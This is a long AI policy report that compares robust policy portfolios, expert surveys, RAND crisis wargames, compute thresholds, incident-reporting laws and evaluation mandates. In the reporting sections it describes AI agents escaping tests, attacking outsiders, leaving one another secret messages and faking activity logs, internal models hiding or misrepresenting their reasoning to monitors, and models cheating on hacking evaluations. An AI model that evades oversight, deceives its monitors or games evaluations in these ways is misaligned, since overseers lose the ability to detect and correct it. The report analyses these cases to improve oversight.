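Some groups require every policy they recommend to be robust on its own. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assessed their request and found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but much less evidence of how much this would speed up AI development or what risks it might pose. It still thinks some preparation is warranted. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) presents the resulting list, in which each policy has to meet five criteria, including a low cost if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* likewise requires each option to do well in all five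 of its scenarios.

The alternative is to require only that the set of policies as a whole be robust. The invented scores illustrate how much difference this can make. One possible set combines the resilience programme from the previous section, the competition policy from the first section (which scored 0, 0 and 3), and either reporting or licensing.

| Set of policies | Short, misalignment | Short, misuse | Long, structural risk |
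| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting, resilience and competition policy | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Licensing, resilience and competition policy | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Licensing fails the "never harmful" test on its own, but the set that contains it passes because the other two policies more than offset its harm in the long world. A government that tests each policy separately would rule out licensing and lose 6 points in the misalignment world, while one that tests the whole set can choose either row.

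Testing all the policies together is better in principle, because people live with their combined effect, but it is harder because the policies may change one another's effects. Licensing could shut out the new companies that the competition policy was meant to help. Marsh warns that chip export controls encourage smuggling, which would make it harder to verify a later deal with China.

A community can also maintain a portfolio more easily than a government can. One researcher can prepare for 2028 while another prepares for 2045, but a country can't both require a licence for a model and let the company release it without one. A legislature might pass the licensing law but never pass the policies meant to offset its harm. Legislators who want to rely on the combined score should therefore put the licence and the competition measures in the same bill, or make the licensing powers expire if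 the other measures don't pass.

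## What comparisons across scenarios have found

The worked examples so far use invented scores. Several groups have collected real judgements, either by asking experts to rate policies under different scenarios and risks or by putting officials into simulated crises. Their conclusions overlap a good deal, and most favour technical experts in government, outside checks on frontier models, and faster reporting or detection of problems. Licences and pauses come up less often. These are all opinions about what the policies would do, since nobody has yet measured their effects.

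### Twenty options for Europe

The most systematic comparison is *AI Preparedness* (2026), by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG staff listed more than forty policy options, largely from earlier work by CFG and its partners, and looked for those that would do well in all five of CFG's scenarios. Seven staff members independently scored each option's urgency, political feasibility and difficulty from 1 to 3, judged how it would perform in each scenario, and named any scenario where it might do harm. They also stated their overall confidence in each option and picked ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options.

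The table covers two of the twenty policies across all five scenarios: hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and funding research that makes models harder to misuse.

| Scenario | What happens | Hiring experts | Hardening models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | Progress slows and open-weight models spread | Valuable, though the stakes are lower | Critical, because more people can misuse open models |
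| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Important for regulating them | Less urgent, because restrictions already limit open models |
| Arms Race | The US and China put speed before safety | Essential for judging risks and acting on them | Essential, because developers neglect safety research |
| Diplomacy | An incident or strong evidence of danger leads to negotiations | Vital for designing and checking agreements | Useful for joint safety work |
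| Takeoff | AI automates its own research | Essential, as in Arms Race | Highly valuable for managing very capable systems |

Hiring helps in every scenario because officials always have to understand the technology. As a cautionary example, CFG cites a 500-page Dutch study that took three and a half years to write and did not mention large language models. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, recruited people from OpenAI and DeepMind within months. The main obstacle is security clearance, which can take 6 to 18 months, a long delay if the timeline is short.

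Hardening is much less certain to work. Anyone can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and CFG concedes that it may be technically impossible to prevent misuse entirely. "Critical" in the Plateau row therefore describes how badly Europe would need the research to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Nobody yet knows how to do hardening, but it has the same scores for urgency, feasibility and difficulty as the other option, which a government has already carried out.

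CFG assessed twenty options in each of five scenarios, and none of its hundred verdicts is negative. At worst, it says an option would be less urgent or less relevant in some scenario. This is partly because CFG was looking for options that hold up across scenarios, but its procedure could also overlook harm. It flagged an option as potentially controversial only when at least three of the seven raters saw significant downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of noticing a real flaw, there is a 65% chance that fewer than three will notice it. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is still 23%, and that figure would be higher if colleagues in the same organisation tend to overlook the same things.

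CFG also asked what would strengthen Europe's position, which is different from what would make people safer. It wants special zones with faster permits for AI data centres, and rates them critical in both Arms Race and Takeoff. More computing power would give Europe more influence in those scenarios, but might also add another competitor to a dangerous race.

CFG also did not vary the threat separately from the timeline. Plateau combines slow progress with misuse of open models, and Takeoff combines fast progress with weakening human oversight. No scenario combines slow progress with serious misalignment. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether hardening is critical in Plateau because progress is slow or because misuse is the main danger there.

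CFG warns governments against adopting only some of the twenty options, because it thinks they work as a system and could fail if adopted in part. Yet the raters judged each option on its own, and CFG acknowledges that its method does not capture how the options affect one another. If Europe needed all twenty, the plan would be fragile. Even if each option had an independent 90% chance of being adopted, the chance of adopting all of them would be about 12%, and CFG rates three of them low on political feasibility.

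### RAND's division of policies

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by argument and do not score them. They call a policy robust if it would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends in AI capabilities, and forums for international coordination. They call other policies "timeline-contingent", such as strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if timelines are short, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs, which makes sense only if they are long. They want officials to state these assumptions openly and reconsider such policies as evidence comes in.

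They also argue that different kinds of policy should respond to different kinds of evidence:

- Security and safety measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, before its release. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.
- Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because these take years to build and stopping and restarting is costly.
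- Help for workers can respond to visible changes in jobs, wages and productivity.

This is more useful than a single date or trigger for everything, but the last two rules have problems. If AI replaced many office workers within a year or two, help that began only when the job losses showed up in the data would come too late. Sarma and colleagues accept this, and want governments to build up retraining programmes and unemployment funds years in advance. Their rule on research works for any timeline, but if the main danger is misalignment, steady support for AI development could make things worse unless safety research keeps up.

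Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing policy but are wary of "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. They note that policy did not change dramatically after AI systems passed professional exams or mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years. They add that thresholds are hard to define in advance and that people dispute their meaning when they are reached. This is a serious objection to the licensing law described earlier, which takes effect only when its trigger occurs. But no law attached consequences to those earlier milestones, so the lack of a response is weak evidence about a trigger with legal force.

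Sarma and colleagues say that many of their robust policies may not be ready under the shortest credible timelines, and recommend starting with whatever governments can do quickly.

GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting of the RAND report, while human researchers directed them, checked facts and revised the text. The report's arguments may still be right, but language models learn from existing writing, so their drafts are more likely to repeat familiar policy ideas. The report's agreement with other think tanks is therefore weaker evidence for those ideas than if people had drafted it.

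### Where rival forecasters agree

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is better evidence in one respect, because it was written jointly by people who had been arguing with each other in public. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

Besides the transparency rules, audits and other oversight described earlier, both sides agree on several points:

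- Independent researchers who test models should have legal protection.
- Governments and companies should invest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, but should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
- Spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it.

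Their reasons differ, which affects how long the agreement will last. Kapoor and Narayanan consider alignment helpful but expect to rely heavily on other ways of controlling AI. *AI 2027* expects those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and therefore treats alignment as extremely important. It also accepts that handing important decisions to AI might make sense one day, once developers have rigorously shown that it is safe, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain a human job. If a government asked whether an AI system should run a power grid, both sides would give the same answer in 2026, but their answers might differ in 2036.

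They differ in a similar way over AI that improves itself. *AI 2027* predicts that it will lead to an explosion in capabilities, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to hold it back. Both sides want governments to watch for rapid, secret progress, but the essay does not set out what a government should do if it found some.

Part of the agreement rested on a shared forecast. Everyone involved thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would be a normal technology until then. On the *AI 2027* side, the three median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project was expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is a less demanding milestone than strong AGI, but if the forecast is right, the period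 in which the two sides agree may be shorter than they thought when they wrote the essay.

### Surveys of experts

A policy can be useful on every timeline but help against only one kind of threat. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by asking experts to rate 27 measures separately against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful bias. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the survey.

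The table lists the eight measures they recommend. For each measure, it gives the share of experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce a particular risk, showing only the risks with the lowest and highest agreement.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% |
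| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59% | 79% |
| Red lines that halt development or release | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Incident reporting and risk assessments tie for first when measures are ranked by their lowest figure, a rough version of maximin. Figures vary least between risks for whistleblower protection and most for filtering, which therefore looks more like a specialised tool. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits when choosing ten measures to use together, even though audits rank only fifth by lowest figure.

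Small differences in the table mean little. The 76 respondents were not a random sample, and even in a random sample of that size, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who answered, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that academics and nonprofit staff may be more worried about AI.

The survey's wording limits it more than its size does. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. Those conditions are the most likely to fail on a short timeline, when the regulator may still lack staff. The researchers also asked whether each measure would effectively reduce the risk, but not by how much or at what cost. The four risks did not include misalignment, so the survey is mostly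 evidence about misuse and some structural harms.

A newer and larger survey includes misalignment but does not rate individual measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons over several rounds and can change their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. They gave one estimate assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and another assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

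| Risk | No further action | With pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Unsafe competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts appear to think that affordable policies could help against all three threats, cutting the four associated risks by roughly two-fifths to three-fifths. Concentration of power falls by the smallest proportion. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to gain from it. All 24 risks stay at 5% or higher, so even believers in these policies expect a lot of danger to remain.

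The figures provide little evidence about which policies would achieve this. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic efforts" short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages. One expert might have had compulsory testing in mind and another voluntary audits. They also note that high estimates have more room to fall. Experts gave estimates only for risks within their expertise, so each figure is based on fewer than 272 people's answers, and the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks without further action runs from 15% to 28%. The estimates stop in 2030, so they don't cover harms that develop slowly over a long timeline.

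### Simulated crises

Wargames test what officials would choose to do under pressure. RAND has run hundreds of simulated crises about advanced AI. In a typical two-hour session, 10 to 16 players discuss an emergency, often in the role of senior officials advising the US president. According to Girven, a RAND researcher, the team had run nine scenarios 52 times by autumn 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours. Three of the scenarios closely resemble the three threat models.

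*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on AI misuse with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their policy recommendations depended on questions they disagreed on, such as whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely increased it, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers.

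*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game about AI misalignment. The game begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in game time, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. Players favoured "mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, backups for critical infrastructure, and a response plan written in advance. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the game.

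*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race between countries, the scenario closest to structural risk. China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks for government support. Girven reports that over six runs, players kept returning to the need to check technical claims, work with frontier developers, analyse AI threats quickly and act on short notice.

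In all three games, players needed to find out faster what was going on: whether a virus was spreading, who had attacked, or whether a company's claim was true. Their preferred responses varied much more. This supports spending early on detection and analysis, which are useful against every threat. It also suggests caution about fixed response plans, since a plan to retaliate against China would be useless or harmful if the attacker turned out to be a runaway program.

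But the design of the games favours preparation. Every session starts with a crisis, so nobody plays through twenty quiet years in which a new agency wastes money or abuses its powers. RAND also set out to learn which capabilities players wished they had, and people asked that during an emergency will usually name many. Games can reveal gaps that planners missed, but not whether filling them would have changed the outcome.

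CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of one day of scenario work with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and might arrive soon. CFG, by contrast, looks for options that help in every future. A government following CIGI's advice would start with the worst scenarios and might choose stronger measures as a result.

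### How much agreement counts for

These groups did not reach their conclusions separately, so their agreement is not persuasive. CFG took many of its options from a paper that its researchers wrote with colleagues at RAND Europe and several universities. Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who were on opposite sides of the joint essay, for feedback on their report.

Agreement among expert panels is stronger evidence when the panels are independent. Suppose a measure has a 50% chance of working, and a panel endorses 80% of measures that work and 40% of those that don't. One endorsement raises the chance that the measure works to 67%. Four endorsements from independent panels raise it to 94%. If all four panels rely on the same reading and the same advisers, the chance stays close to 67% however many reports they publish.

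Some of the people most likely to object are also missing from these comparisons. Few industry experts answered the survey by Uuk and colleagues, and neither side of the joint essay shares Thierer's view that new rules usually do more harm than good. Agreement among people who already worry about AI is reasonable evidence that a measure addresses their worries, but much weaker evidence that it would not backfire by protecting large companies or giving officials too much power.

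Experts also agree more easily on a general policy than on its specific legal requirements. An "independent audit" could mean that a company pays a firm to check whether it followed its own safety plan, or that a government tester can block a release. Clark considered a modest improvement in security a safe choice and extreme security a gamble, and the risk of audits probably also depends on how strong they are. Legislators cannot learn how strong to make audits from a survey about audits in general.

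Uuk and colleagues want researchers to collect data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. For the worst risks, though, it would take far too long for such data to show whether a rule works. If a rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one rises from 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule had worked.

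Near misses are more common and could provide an answer much sooner. A regulator might find, for example, that AI agents escaped from tests 40 times in one year and 20 times in the next. But a law that makes companies report such escapes will probably raise the recorded number at first, even if the true number is falling. To tell whether escapes are becoming more or less common, the regulator would need a measurement from before the law took effect, or inspectors who look for incidents themselves.

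## Compute and developer reporting

Regulators can count how often AI agents escape from tests only if companies have to report it. Reporting laws require this, and most also require developers to explain how they check whether their models are dangerous, but they otherwise leave companies largely free to build what they like. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents such laws as a way to ease the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, because they give governments evidence while they decide.

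Most of these laws use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Computation is counted in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, and the usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. This measure is convenient because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

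### Four sets of rules

| Rule | Who has to report | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department rule | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Send the government safety test results and details of security | Abandoned |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the European AI Office designates | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | In force |
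| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish safety plans and model reports, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a public register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

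The Commerce Department's rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and some conservatives objected to that legal basis. Winter and Bullock write that the government eventually abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The rule's failure to survive a change of president is a serious weakness, because its records become more useful the longer they run.

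The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the rule ended. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and European rules, traces most state thresholds to Biden's order.

The EU's thresholds are lower. Developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, and the duties in the table apply from 10^25. The Act describes those duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed it, according to CFG. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU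 can now inspect AI models* (2026).

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services opened registration in November, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What the public sees and what only officials see

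Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them send it to a government agency. Publication lets academics, rivals and campaigners check what a company claims. Confidential reports can go into more detail because they don't reveal trade secrets to competitors or vulnerabilities to hackers.

California uses both public and confidential reporting. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services confidentially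 receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company.

Outsiders have already used a published safety plan to check a developer's conduct. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its own plan required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group could not have made that comparison if the plan had been confidential. But in California, only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer with the full set of duties, and 0.01% for one with sales of $10 billion. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, which is also a small sum for a large company.

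Confidential reports are useful only if their recipients can act on them. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle such detailed information, and would prefer that the federal government collect it. New York's AI office announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

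The states also differ in what they can share with other government bodies. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that New York may share both incident reports and summaries of internal risks. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but not the internal summaries, which it restricts to staff who need to know. The agency best placed to respond might therefore never see a summary showing that a model could design weapons.

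### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take one twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10^24, by October 2026. That is below both the EU and American thresholds.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after three years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
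| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Tenfold | 10^23 | 12 months |

The rate at which the computation needed falls is uncertain. In Bernardi and colleagues' GPT-3 example, the price fell tenfold over two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Cheaper chips probably explain part of that fall, so the computation needed may have fallen more slowly than the price.

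A fixed threshold therefore tends to catch the first model with a dangerous ability and miss later models with the same ability. This matters much more for misuse than for misalignment, because a criminal can do plenty of damage with an ability that was new two years ago, while the most worrying system for misalignment is probably the newest one at a leading company.

The threshold can also cover too much. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, feared its threshold would eventually cover routine AI development while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.8 million in ten years, and many ordinary companies could afford it.

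SB 1047 tried to avoid this by adding a $100 million cost threshold to its threshold of 10^26 operations. Within months, DeepSeek's final training run reportedly cost under $6 million, about a seventeenth of the bill's cost threshold. If costs fell threefold each year, they would take more than two and a half years to drop that far.

The comparison exaggerates the drop because a final run is only part of the expense. CSIS notes that hundreds of experiments led up to DeepSeek's model. A Michigan bill would account for this by covering models that cost more than $5 million in computing if their developer had also spent $100 million on developing models over the previous twelve months. A company could then no longer avoid coverage by citing one cheap run, although a small team that copied its methods could still avoid it.

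California's law counts the computation used for training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but it doesn't mention the computation a model uses when it works on a task. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and spends another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. If the developer instead spends those extra operations on running the model longer on each problem, the total stays at 8 × 10^25 and the law does not apply, even if the model solves just as many problems. As companies rely more on running many agents for long periods, training computation will become a worse measure of what their systems can do.

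Outsiders also struggle to tell which developers are above the threshold. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that by May 2026 only three models had passed 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, SB 53 would cover two developers. The real number is probably higher, since none of the three models is Anthropic's, and outsiders often have to guess how much computation a company used. New York's register should help, because the state will publish the names of large developers that have filed.

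The simplest remedy is to let an agency change who has to report. The European AI Office can designate a dangerous model even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. That is probably good enough on a long timeline, but if AI progress is fast, a model could become obsolete while legislators debate whether to cover it.

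### The attack that didn't count

The Hugging Face attack in July was the first major test of California's law, and the law did not require a report. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

California, New York and Illinois share the threshold, which is their definition of a "critical safety incident". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted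 it met all of them, and considered the last the hardest to meet.

The definition requires companies to know too much before they file a report, because it makes deception one of the conditions for filing. In late August, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception, but it took an investigation to find this. Arnold and Llerena object that companies shouldn't need this kind of information to file a report, since the report should supply it.

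Officials wouldn't necessarily learn much from a report of a qualifying incident either. California requires the report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Officials would still not know how hard it was for the agents to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. A company could send a brief notice while it dealt with the emergency and a full account later. Their requirement would have covered the July attack under almost any reading. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published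 recommendations, not yet law, that include wider incident reporting and more openness about AI systems that design their successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

A wider reporting duty needs more staff. If it produced 500 reports a year and each took two days to read and follow up, the work would take 1,000 days a year, or between four and five full-time people. That is a trivial expense for a state the size of California, but an office that has just made its first hire could easily miss an important report among the 500.

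### Models that never reach the public

Reporting is most useful against misalignment if it covers models before release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

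If developers keep their models private, some current reporting duties would never apply. In California, a developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. A company could use a model internally for years to write code and run experiments without publishing a report. Keeping the model private might protect the public from misuse, but it does little about misalignment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

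The confidential summaries partly fill this gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Three months is a long time if timelines are short. On METR's faster trend, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 70% in that time. Arnold and Llerena also point out that if a company only has to report the assessments it carries out, and they don't have to meet a minimum standard, it has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. California requires large developers to describe how they assess internal risks and to follow that description, so they can't skip the assessments entirely, but they largely set their own standard.

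A company also can't report what it doesn't know. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them, so a developer could honestly report that a model had behaved well and be wrong. Reporting therefore works better against misalignment that staff have noticed and might prefer to keep quiet than against misalignment nobody has detected.

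### Reporting in the six cases

| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Mixed. Officials hear about dangerous abilities at leading companies, but not about criminals using small open-weight models. | Weak unless the threshold changes, because more and more dangerous models fall below it. |
| Misalignment | Good if reports cover internal models and arrive quickly. Poor if duties begin at release. | Good. Years of incident records help researchers see which failures recur. |
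| Structural risk | Limited. Reports may show that one company is far ahead, but not how it will use its lead. | Weakest. Reports about models contain little on wages, market shares or political influence. |

Reporting is weak in the misuse row because the reports describe developers, and the attacker is usually somebody else. Once a model's weights are public, its developer may not know who is running it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open models are already available for anyone to modify, and that many come from overseas. A long timeline could widen this gap, as in CFG's Plateau scenario. Officials would learn more about such crimes from reports by hospitals, banks and utilities that have been attacked than from reports by AI companies.

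American laws barely cover structural risk because they define catastrophe in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage. A company that gained enormous political influence without causing such harm would have nothing to report under that definition. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but it still deals with what a model might do and not with what happens to the labour market.

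In the invented scores from the first section, reporting got its highest score, 3, in the short misalignment world. That score assumed reporting covers models still inside the company. If reporting duties began only at release, a score of 1 might be fairer, and reporting's largest regret would rise from 6 to 8.

### Leaks, false comfort and other ways to backfire

Detailed reports are attractive to spies and thieves. The Commerce Department rule would have collected descriptions of how each leading company protects its model weights, which could help someone steal them. Sharing reports more widely makes them more useful but adds places from which they can leak. If each agency that holds a copy has an independent 3% chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach is 3% with one agency and about 14% with five. Governments can reduce the damage by collecting less. An official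 deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know that its weights are secure, but probably doesn't need the layout of the data centre.

False reassurance may do more harm, because it is harder to notice. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that rules for only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". The law that followed has the same problem with incidents. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state reads the law as not requiring a report of the Hugging Face attack, so the totals could show few or no incidents after a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. A legislator who took that as evidence of safety would be worse off than one with no figures. California could avoid most of the confusion by publishing the law's definition of a critical safety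 incident next to the totals, along with known incidents that fell outside it.

The present laws place a lighter burden on small companies. A developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. Companies already have most of this information. The burden could grow if legislators lowered the threshold to cover efficient models and kept adding duties, or if every state wrote its own forms and deadlines. Legislators can lower the threshold for a simple notice and still require the longer reports only from companies with large revenues.

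Finally, rivals may race harder once they know each other's progress, as some models of competition between developers predict. A company that learns it is six months behind might cut its safety testing to catch up. Confidential reports avoid this unless they leak, and public reports on a model that customers can already use add little to what rivals can learn by trying it. The risk is greatest for public reports on unreleased models, so governments have good reason to collect most information about those models privately.

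## Mandatory evaluations

An evaluation mandate is a law that requires structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. It makes someone find out more about a company's models, while reporting laws mostly collect what the company already knows. Stronger mandates also let officials choose the tester or act on the result.

### From a test to a safer model

A test makes people safer only if four steps all go right:

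1. Choose a danger to test for, such as help with making a biological weapon.
2. Elicit the ability, which means getting the model to show the most it can do.
3. Set a limit, preferably in advance, above which the result is unacceptable.
4. Act on the result, for instance by adding safeguards or holding the model back.

If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, the whole chain works only about 41% of the time.

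Evaluations can test for the wrong danger. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how useful models would be to criminal hackers when, in July 2026, some of the models attacked outsiders on their own initiative. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute called this "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm can come not only from people who misuse agents but also from agents that exceed their instructions.

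Elicitation often falls short because testers have less time and computing power than a determined attacker. UK AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each try. A test that allows one try per task gives it a score of 5%, but an attacker who can make 50 independent tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A model may also look more capable than it is if it cheats by finding the answers. UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

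Limits are hard to set because nobody knows how a test score translates into danger. If a model's score on a biology test rises from 60% to 70%, the chance of an attack might double or not change at all. A company that sets its own limit can also move it when a model comes close.

Even a correct decision to hold a model back may delay the spread of its capabilities only briefly. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. METR, which had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025, similarly concluded that testing abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*).

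### Who tests, and on whose terms

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the other leading companies have similar voluntary arrangements. Each company decides what its testers may see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could veto it, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

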